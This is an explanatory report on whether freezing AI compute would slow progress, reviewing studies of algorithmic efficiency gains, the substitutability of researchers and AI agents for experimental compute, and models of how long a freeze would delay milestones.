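In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the inventions behind the measured progress. The 2024 estimate implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient over roughly a decade to 2023, so the gains from individual inventions should multiply to about that number. For each invention, they measured the compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a level of performance divided by the compute the new method needs to reach the same level. If the old method takes 6 units and the new one takes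 2, the gain is 3.

They began with ablation experiments, in which researchers change one part of a working model back to an older version and measure how much more compute it then needs. Their model was a small Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, with 3.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). Most of the gains were modest. The modern way of encoding each word's position in the text cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.44. A better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, cut it by a factor of 1.67, and moving the step that rescales the model's internal signals cut it by a factor of 1.87. The choice between common schedules for the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment is, made a difference of less than 5%.

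The gains also did not multiply when the changes were combined. Judging by the separate tests, four changes that developers have made since the original Transformer of 2017 should together have produced a 3.55-fold gain. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed all four at once, the difference was only 1.33-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car may run worse than a Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, so testing one part at a time exaggerates what each new part contributed.

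The changes whose value did not depend on the size of the training run gave a combined gain of less than 10-fold. Some improvements were too hard to test on small models, including better data and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each word. Adding published estimates for these still left the total gain at small scale below 100-fold, compared with the expected 22,000-fold.

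Gundlach and colleagues then asked whether some inventions are worth more in larger training runs. They compared Transformers with LSTMs, the leading design for language models before 2017. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and carries a running memory forward, while a Transformer can compare all the words it has seen directly. They trained both designs at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformers, and recorded the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word. Some of that loss, which they put at 1.9, comes from unpredictability in the text that no model could remove. The rest fell along a smooth curve as compute rose:

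loss − 1.9 = k × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, k is a constant, and α measures how quickly more compute reduces the loss. α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so each tenfold increase in a Transformer's training compute multiplies its advantage over an LSTM by about 2.4 (10 to the power of 0.093/0.067 − 1). Within the experiment, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher level. Extrapolating to the compute typical of a notable model in 2017 gives an advantage of about 77 times. Reversing the four later changes hardly affected α, so their value seems to be about the same at any scale.

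The other change that mattered more at scale was a correction to how developers divide training compute between model size and data. In 2020 OpenAI researchers recommended spending most of any extra compute on a bigger model. With ten times the compute, a developer following their formula would train a model about 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 DeepMind researchers showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that size and data should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. The gain from switching to the newer formula is small in small training runs and grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from published formulas, and they acknowledge that nobody knows which formula many developers were following.

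The researchers extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounted for a factor of 352, the corrected balance for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent improvements made up 88% of the total. The 22,000 figure is still about 6.5 times larger than this total, and better data or untested inventions might account for the difference.

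For a training run of 10^16 FLOP, which a single modern AI chip can perform in under a minute, the same decade of inventions gave only about a 20-fold efficiency gain. That is less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for chips, would predict over ten years. A developer confined to small training runs could therefore read every published paper and still get only a small part of the benefit. Compute and algorithms seem to be more complementary than the formula for effective compute implies.

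### Why the measured rate depends on the baseline

Researchers can measure rapid algorithmic progress when there is none, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) explains with a hypothetical example. Suppose that everybody switched from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then invented nothing for seven years, while training runs kept growing. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM might be ten times as large in 2025 as it was in 2018, only because the runs are bigger. Anyone measuring against the LSTM would record this as a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

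Gundlach and colleagues show the same effect with a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained on more compute than the last. The models' efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it stays constant at twice that of ordinary Transformers. Both results are correct, but a government considering a freeze needs to know how much researchers could improve on today's methods at today's scale, and a comparison with LSTMs doesn't measure that.

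### How far the small experiments reach

The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight chips of a type that Nvidia introduced in 2017. The 2023 figures extend the fitted curves to at least ten thousand times the compute of any run in the experiment, so small errors in α have a large effect. When Gundlach and colleagues decreased or increased the difference between the two values of α by a quarter, keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, so the conclusion about where the gains came from is more robust than the estimate of the total.

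Better tuning might also narrow the gap between LSTMs and Transformers. Developers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers, but hardly anyone has tried to scale up LSTMs since 2017. Researchers once thought that a simple optimiser was inherently worse for Transformers than the usual one, and later found that most of the difference disappeared with the right settings. Better settings could help LSTMs in the same way, though the gains would have to grow with scale to change the result.

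Other omissions suggest that the experiments understate the importance of scale. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant 2-fold gain from mixture-of-experts designs. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites two papers in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. These estimates are hard to reconcile, but both are well above 2.

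Forethought also expects reinforcement learning to depend on scale. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and learns from its successes, so a model too weak to solve any of them has no successes to learn from. This is plausible, and it matters because much of the recent improvement in AI has come from reinforcement learning. But nobody has published a measurement of how the technique's value changes with compute.

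In the February 2026 review, Ho gave the best reason to think that scale-dependence is not the whole explanation. Leading models had improved over the previous year although training compute had not grown much. He thinks better data explain this more easily than algorithms that improve with scale. But the companies' total compute, including what they used for experiments, kept growing quickly, so the year's progress does not show what would happen if compute were frozen.

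### Progress with compute held fixed

A more direct way to predict the effect of a freeze is to keep the size of the training run constant and compare methods from different years. Patel and Han (2026) did this for pretraining in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on different combinations of recipe and text with up to 10^19 FLOP. They tested the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions.

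At the largest size, newer text alone raised efficiency by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes alone raised it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both together raised it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years. Here too, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains, which is about 44.

The table compares these results with the earlier calculation. Its last column shows the logarithm of each yearly gain divided by the logarithm of 13.5, the measured yearly growth of effective compute.

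| Evidence | Yearly gain with compute fixed | Share of the growth rate left |
|---|---|---|
| All measured algorithmic progress continues | 3 | 42% |
| Forethought, 10^18 FLOP, 2017–2025 | 1.9 | 25% |
| Patel and Han, 10^19 FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 17% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 10^16 FLOP, 2012–2023 | 1.3 | 10% |

Forethought's figure comes from an earlier version of the Gundlach paper, so the two are not independent. Nearly all of the gain in that row comes from the single switch to Transformers. Without another invention of that importance, the yearly gain would be much smaller.

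The table may still underestimate how much algorithms could improve during a freeze at today's scale. All of these measurements come from models far smaller than the leading ones, and researchers who find a new scale-dependent method during a freeze would get its full value at whatever size the freeze allows. Forethought points out that larger runs may also allow new kinds of improvement that nobody has had long to explore. A freeze at 10^26 FLOP might therefore leave researchers with more to find than one at 10^18, but past progress at small scale can't show whether it would.

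Patel and Han's result also suggests that "algorithmic progress" may be the wrong name. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* (2025), Millidge had already argued that the term misdescribes the progress that added compute doesn't explain. Developers now filter text far more carefully, pay experts to write it, and use models to generate it. This matters for substitution because the gains from better data may not continue. Most of the newer collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same crawl of the web, and there is a limit to how much more careful selection from a fixed stock can help. Patel and Han also suspect that large models benefit less from careful selection, because they have the capacity to learn from poor text as well as good.

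Some data improvements reuse the compute that trained an earlier model. In distillation, developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's performance with about 3% of the training compute. Researchers who count only the smaller model's compute will record a very large gain in efficiency, but the stronger model had to be trained first. As Ho notes, distillation does not by itself let developers get beyond the best model they can already train. During a freeze, it would reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities without advancing the frontier much.

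Byrnes notes that training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019, while nanochat, a recent small model, matches it for $73, about 600 times less. He guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, software tuned to the hardware for 2.5, and better data for 8. The last three multiply to 100, or about 1.9 times a year over seven years. He says he is no expert and the breakdown is rough. If it is near the truth, software made an old capability cheaper at about the same pace as Forethought's figure for fixed compute, and data contributed more than any other factor.

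### Whether scarcity would redirect research

All of this evidence comes from a period when compute was growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues, who accept that past progress favoured large runs, suggest in an appendix that the growth of compute may be the reason. They first describe an extreme case in which better algorithms are useless without more compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose an AI system's capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute, A is the quality of the algorithms, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further to 20 adds nothing, because compute is now the limit. If T also rises to 20, capability rises to 400. Under this model, a freeze on compute would stop progress as soon as the algorithms had caught up with the compute.

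But past progress at fixed compute would be a poor guide to what would happen if compute stopped growing for a long time, because few researchers were trying to achieve it. While training runs grow severalfold each year, a method that helps in next year's larger run is more useful than one that works best at a size developers will soon outgrow. Researchers without much compute also can't tell whether a method meant for huge runs works. If growth stopped, researchers would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as some academic laboratories already do. Lancashire's machine-makers made a similar shift when American cotton ran short and they turned to Indian cotton.

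The weakness of this reply is that compute is already expensive, so developers already have strong reasons to use less of it. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on chips, data centres and the like between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI. A method that saved a tenth of the compute at any scale could be worth close to a billion dollars a quarter to that company alone. Ho thinks that large gains at fixed compute are probably hard to find, since otherwise researchers would have found them. A freeze would shift effort away from methods that need larger runs, and this redirected research would probably recover some of the lost progress, though there is no good basis for saying how much.

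Larger experiments could settle part of the disagreement. Researchers could train models with the recipes of 2019, 2022 and 2025 at a series of sizes up to, say, 10^23 FLOP and see whether the newer recipes' advantage keeps growing. If it stopped growing, less of the measured progress would be due to scale, and a freeze would slow progress less than Gundlach and colleagues' results imply. AI companies probably have some of this data already, because they compare new methods with old ones before committing to an expensive run. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish efficiency estimates at several scales.

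Such an experiment would not test the reply about redirected research, since every recipe in it would date from the years of growth. A test of that reply would have to give research teams a fixed amount of compute for several years and judge them only on the best model they could train with it. If efficiency at that size rose much faster than 1.57 times a year and kept rising, scarcity would have redirected research successfully. If the gains shrank each year, compute would be the limit. Teams working on small models today don't provide a clean test, because they borrow from people with far more compute. Nanochat's training text, for instance, came from a collection whose makers had used a much larger language model to judge which web pages were educational.

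## Whether researchers and AI agents can replace experimental compute

Estimates of how much progress would continue if compute were frozen usually assume that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate, but researchers use compute to find better algorithms. To test a change to the way a model learns, they train one model with the change and one without it, then compare the two. Many ideas fail, and it is hard to predict which ones will, so an AI company runs a great many of these tests. The compute used for them is called experimental compute, as opposed to the compute that trains or runs a released model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs took 10%.

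The two main inputs to algorithm research are experimental compute and the labour of the people or AI agents who design the experiments, write the code and interpret the results. If labour can replace compute, a company that loses chips can compensate by adding researchers and choosing its experiments more carefully. If the two are complements, a cap on compute slows the search for better algorithms as well as the training of models, and beyond some point extra researchers don't help because they have to wait for chips.

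In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson works out how fast research could go before it reached that point. He uses the CES formula with equal weights on compute and labour, and treats its output as the speed of algorithmic progress. When σ is below 1, even unlimited labour can raise the speed to no more than

2^(σ/(1 − σ)) × K

times today's, where K is experimental compute as a multiple of today's. The second column of the table gives his results with compute frozen at its present level. The third applies the same formula to a cut to a tenth.

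| σ | Top speed with today's compute | Top speed with a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0.71 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 3.2 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 | 102 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

Estimates of σ for capital and labour in the wider economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, and one estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7. If σ is also 0.7 for AI research, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress only about sixfold with today's chips, and could not maintain the present pace with a tenth of them. If σ is 0.83, maintaining the present pace with a tenth of the chips would be possible, but would take about 81 times as much labour as companies use now.

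### Two estimates from the same four companies

Manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on AI companies. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Their method relies on prices. A company that wants the most research for its money will use more of whichever input becomes relatively cheaper, and the size of the shift shows how well that input can do the other's job. In symbols:

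ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

Here K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute, a company will use about 20% more compute per employee when σ is 2, but only about 5% more when σ is 0.5. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the period, and compute per employee rose by even more. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes.

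Whitfill and Wu then changed the definition of the compute input. A test on a tiny model may not predict what happens in a huge one, so researchers may need experiments close in size to the leading models. The number of these a company can run depends on its research compute divided by the compute in its largest training runs. Training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of arithmetic became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, so they probably couldn't easily replace these experiments with researchers. When Whitfill and Wu added training compute to the regression to account for experiment size, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing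 without extra near-frontier experiments.

Neither estimate uses observed research compute, because the companies don't publish it. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and assumed the same ratio for every company in every year. That ratio is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figure of nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs that year. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the first estimate if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

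The assumption is a bigger problem for the second estimate. It holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant across years, even though Whitfill and Wu wanted to measure that number's effect. Because they calculated research compute as a third of training compute, the assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the close fit is not much evidence. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

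The first estimate rests on better data, but it is fragile too. It falls to 1.49 when only data from 2020 onwards are used, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They describe such results as qualitatively similar, although a value below 1 means that researchers and compute are complements rather than substitutes. In practice the difference may not matter much, since at 0.89 the ceiling is about 300 times today's speed. The staff figures also include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

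Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give research teams random amounts of labour and compute, then compare the teams' progress. Using AI agents for the labour could make this cheaper. Companies could also ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

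### Reasons to expect a high ceiling

Davidson gives several reasons why σ should be higher for AI research than for factories. Economists have usually measured σ where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas AI agents could multiply research labour a thousandfold. σ usually rises over years as firms adjust, but fast-thinking agents might adjust in days or weeks. The economic estimates also describe what happens when a firm adds workers, not when its workers become cleverer. In a survey he cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best.

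Davidson also argues that as algorithms become more efficient, a fixed stock of chips can run more of the experiments that research needs at a given level of ability. A sceptic can answer that the leading models become more capable too, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Davidson replies that the number the world could run has fallen over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

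This history counts against a very low σ, but it doesn't show that researchers can do without large experiments. Research staff multiplied over the same decade. Training runs also grew, which may explain some of the progress if inventions are worth more at larger scale.

Davidson also argues that developers need only one way to get around a shortage of compute. They might learn to predict the results of large experiments from small ones, build better tools around existing models, or have models generate training data. Experimental compute would block progress only if every such method needed a lot of it. He thinks σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1, mainly because lower values imply ceilings that he finds implausible after talking to AI researchers. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

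### What AI agents can do with fewer experiments

Much of this argument depends on how well AI can choose experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this on eight research tasks. The model being tested described each experiment in words, and a coding agent, the same one in every run, carried it out on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Each run could use up to 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task served as the standard. If that attempt took 40 hours to reach a score and a model took 20, the model's compute multiplier was 2.

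Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

So a better choice of experiments can replace some compute. But the 2.3 figure compares two levels of skill, so it is not an estimate of σ, which describes how far additional labour can make up for compute as compute becomes scarcer. Jaffe and Sherburn came closer to measuring this when they made an older model, Opus 5.0, think for longer between experiments. It became 1.38 times as efficient with its chip time, at a total cost 53% higher, though the confidence interval includes no improvement. An agent that could accurately predict an experiment's result would not need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict results from descriptions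 of experiments, and the best predictions were about halfway between a naive guess and the limit set by random variation.

These tasks were easier to score than most research at AI companies. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose the problems, and deciding what to work on is a large part of research. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a newly invented component, but neither did any of the human ones.

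The models' final scores have improved more slowly than their efficiency. Relative to the experts' scores, they double about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The models' speed at reaching a good human result may be improving faster than their ability to surpass it. The multiplier also measures time saved on the same chip, not a reduction in the number of chips needed.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a small experiment in which AI agents looked for a way to get a weak model to supervise a stronger one reliably. Two human researchers had recovered about 23% of the performance lost to weak supervision in a week, while the agents recovered 97%, using about $18,000 of compute. But the result did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic releases. Agents may produce many promising results on small models, but researchers will still need larger experiments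 to find out which hold.

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday in OpenAI's research organisation, and that the number of experiments per active experimenter was at a record high. If agents were mainly replacing experiments, we might expect researchers to run fewer of them. But OpenAI's compute had also grown a great deal, so these figures can't separate the effect of agents from the effect of more compute. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease.

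OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The improvement makes research labour more plentiful. To estimate σ, OpenAI would also have to report how much progress its teams made with different amounts of compute.

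### Agents run on chips too

AI labour itself uses compute. The median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of agents a day at list prices in mid-August, and $2,400 by the November report. The highest figure was $23,000 a day (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*). In July OpenAI said the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

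Jaffe and Sherburn did not count the computing used to run the agents toward their 40-hour limit. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average. At most $100 of that was chip time for experiments, so most of the money was spent on running AI models. Some of this model spending paid for the coding agent, which the human experts also used. Running models would be a smaller share of the cost in frontier research, where the same amount of thinking can direct an experiment on thousands of chips.

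Suppose that agents do all the research labour at a company, and a government cuts the company's total compute to a tenth. The best split of the remaining chips gives it a tenth as many agents and a tenth as much compute for experiments. In the CES formula, research effort then falls to a tenth whatever the value of σ. If people had supplied the labour, the same cut would have left 43% of research effort at σ = 2 and 18% at σ = 0.5. Automation therefore makes research more vulnerable to a cut in total compute, at least at first. Davidson notes that, in principle, an infinite number of AIs could replace experiments by doing a neural network's arithmetic themselves. That would not help a company short of chips, because the AIs would need far more chips than the experiment.

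Agents could make up for the loss by needing less compute to run. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled research with a fixed number of chips and people. As AI learns to do more kinds of research task, the same chips have to cover more work, so continued acceleration also requires each chip to do more. In his central estimate, each doubling of accumulated research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of his simulations, a figure he says is not a probability. His model leaves out experimental compute, and acceleration would be harder to sustain at a company whose experiments compete with its agents for chips.

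Restricting one use of compute has less effect if researchers can use the chips for something else. In August 2026 OpenAI required its staff to run its Astra model only in more secure research environments. Over the following week, the chips allocated to models of that class fell by 59% in the workloads OpenAI analysed, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the decline. OpenAI measured only how many chips were used, and the redirected experiments may have been less useful.

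### Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

Better algorithms make agents more capable, and more capable agents can find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a self-sustaining acceleration if it makes progress faster and faster without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. A freeze on compute would then fail to stop AI from speeding up. Their condition multiplies three responses:

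return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

They set the first term at 1, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. This makes the third term about 6.5, so the second term must exceed 1/6.5, which means each extra point has to raise research productivity by at least about 15%.

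If algorithmic efficiency triples in a year, capability rises by about 7.1 points (6.5 × ln 3). Research effort must then triple for efficiency to triple again the next year, so effort must grow by about 15% per point of capability, continuously compounded.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure from a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Claude models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help, so a fourfold gain in output works out to about 9% per point (ln 4 / 16). At that rate, a year's gain in algorithms would less than double research effort, and progress would slow unless other inputs grew.

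The 9% is probably too high as an average for the period, since Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat below fourfold. But Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is increasing, and newer evidence supports them. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) examined a November report on Anthropic by METR, which evaluates AI models. She concluded that the company's progress was already at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI.

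Anthropic's progress could double without being self-sustaining, because its compute was also growing. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that more productive researchers give a company a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments, and that counting this effect brings AI's share below half. He thinks this favours rules that restrict research compute. In one of his formulas, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute is fixed, quadrupling labour multiplies progress by only 2.1, which would reduce the 9% per point to about 5%.

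Better agents also waste fewer experiments, a benefit that Jaffe and Sherburn include and Cunningham and colleagues left out. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, the compute multiplier doubled with every 4.6 points of capability, so each point was equivalent to about 15% more experimental compute. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that if this held in frontier research and agents directed every experiment, acceleration would be self-sustaining for most plausible values of the remaining unknown, the return to having better researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people and more than about 30% went to experiments, acceleration would not be self-sustaining for any of those values. Experiments may well take that much, given their share of OpenAI's compute in 2024.

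## How long a compute freeze would delay AI, and what follows when it ends

Under a compute freeze, companies keep the chips they have but add no more. A freeze would slow the search for better algorithms as well as the training of models, because experiments and AI agents both run on chips. The length of the delay depends on how fast algorithms keep improving during the freeze and how much of the lost progress companies recover after it ends.

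### A model that ties progress to compute

Whitfill and colleagues built the simplest model of a slowdown. They measure capability by the time horizon, usually at 50% reliability, and start from two relations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

growth rate of A = k × E^λ / A^β

C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency, and F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon. E is experimental compute, and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments speed up research, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and colleagues leave out researchers because they assume that compute, not labour, limits the pace of research.

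Algorithms can improve at a steady rate only if E^λ rises as fast as A^β. Otherwise the growing difficulty of finding ideas drags the rate down. In terms of growth rates, the condition is

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.

If λ and β are equal, for example, experimental compute has to triple every year for algorithmic efficiency to triple every year. The time horizon then grows at the rate

γ × (growth of C + growth of A),

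where γ (gamma) is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454, so ten times the effective compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. If training compute and experimental compute grow at the same rate, both terms in the brackets are proportional to that rate. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon.

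A freeze has a much larger effect in this model than in the earlier calculation, where 42% of the growth in effective compute continued. Here, algorithms keep improving in the long run only because experimental compute keeps growing, so a freeze eventually stops all growth in effective compute.

Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates. Under the model, this is possible only if γ stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues tested whether it does using their comparison of large and small models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They fitted a single slope to 30 observations, many of them horizons inferred from other tests. The slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and test. Meta had trained Llama models of every size on the same text, so the ratio of data to model size varied. After adjusting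 for this, the slope explained 95% of the variation.

The largest models still fell a little below the line, which may mean that extra compute brings diminishing returns. If so, a slowdown in compute causes a longer delay, and one-week tasks arrive seven years late in the forecast instead of two. But the test covers only the link from training compute to the time horizon, while the effect of a freeze depends mainly on the link from experimental compute to algorithms.

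Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its spending, which imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. Agents would then manage one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. They would reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after compute growth slows.

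AI has since progressed faster than these dates imply. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the leading models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months under the old trend. At the new pace, models would reach one-month tasks after about two more doublings, in mid-2027, before the projected slowdown begins.

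The faster pace is also hard to reconcile with the theory, which requires a constant ratio between horizon growth and compute growth. *METR time horizons now 10x year* attributed the faster growth to reinforcement learning and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training took up a sizeable share of companies' compute. Alternatively, AI agents may have begun to speed up research. A freeze would delay AI about as much as the model implies under the first explanation, and less under the second. Some of the change may also come from the measurements. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found the trend somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks, and included human timings for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks.

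### A complete freeze

Strictly, the proportional rule describes where growth settles after a change in compute. When compute is still growing quickly, Whitfill and colleagues expect algorithms to adjust within months. After a complete freeze the adjustment takes far longer, and most of the remaining progress happens during it. If algorithms are improving at a rate g when the freeze begins, solving the second relation with E held constant gives their efficiency t years later:

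A(t)/A(0) = (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

Suppose algorithmic efficiency has been tripling every year, so g = ln 3 ≈ 1.1. With β = 1, algorithms become 6.5 times as efficient in five years (1 + 1.1 × 5), compared with 243 times (3^5) if the old pace had continued. The percentage rate of improvement halves in the first eleven months, and after five years it is less than a sixth of its initial level.

The table repeats the calculation for other values of β. Its last column gives the time researchers would need to match a normal year's 13.5-fold growth in effective compute by improving algorithms alone.

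| β | Gain in algorithmic efficiency after five years | Time to make one normal year's progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ideas never get harder) | 243 | 2.4 years |
| 0.5 | 14 | 4.9 years |
| 1 | 6.5 | 11 years |
| 2 | 3.5 | 82 years |

A technology that was one year away when the freeze began would arrive about four years late at β = 0.5 and ten years late at β = 1. Nobody knows β well. From years of steady growth, we can estimate only the ratio λ/β, and Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for OpenAI. If doubling the number of experiments doubles the pace of research, λ is 1 and β is about 1. If many experiments duplicate one another, λ might be 0.5, and then β is also about 0.5. The two cases fit past data equally well but imply very different delays. To tell them apart, we would need data from a period in which experimental compute grew at a clearly different rate.

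γ converts these figures into effects on the time horizon. With β = 1, the time horizon would lengthen about 2.3-fold during a five-year freeze. Without the freeze, it would lengthen about 380-fold over the same period at the original pace of one doubling every seven months.

Adding researchers to the model slightly reduces the predicted slowdown. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues assume that researchers supply about two-thirds of the research input and compute supplies the rest, with σ = 1 between them. OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6-fold a year. With these numbers, halving the growth of compute slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. If compute froze and hiring continued at the same rate, growth in algorithmic efficiency would settle at about 35% a year, and the time horizon would double roughly every five years. If σ is below 1, the extra staff would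 contribute less.

AI agents could change the result far more. Suppose that better algorithms make agents more useful, so that total research effort rises in proportion to A^φ (phi). Setting A to 1 at the start of the freeze, the growth rate becomes

growth rate of A = g × A^(φ − β).

When φ is smaller than β, progress still slows, but less than the table implies. When the two are equal, algorithms keep improving threefold a year and the 42% figure is correct. When φ is larger, progress speeds up even without new chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* expresses this last condition as r > 1, where r is the return to software research once AI does the research.

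Whitfill and colleagues assume in their main model that compute is the only research input, so more AI labour can't speed up progress. They say their forecasts hold only until a software-only acceleration begins. The long delays they forecast therefore show what a compute slowdown would do if experiments remained the bottleneck, not whether such an acceleration will begin.

### Why the starting date matters

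The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes both researchers and AI agents. It predicts when AI will reach milestones such as the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates coding. Under one set of assumptions, the Automated Coder arrives in 2030. If compute for training and experiments stops growing at the start of 2027, it arrives in 2039. If growth stops at the start of 2029, it arrives in March 2031, only about a year later than without a freeze.

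The gap between nine years and one arises because a freeze stops compute from growing but leaves existing chips running, so research slows only gradually. By 2029 the company in the model has several times the compute it had in 2027 and needs little more to reach the milestone. The later freeze does more to slow what comes afterwards. Superintelligence follows the Automated Coder by 16 months without a freeze, but by four years if compute is fixed from 2029.

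By mid-2026 the AI Futures Project had moved its forecasts slightly earlier. Under one member's assumptions, the updated model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. A freeze at the start of 2027 would now probably delay that milestone by less than nine years, because less progress remains to be made.

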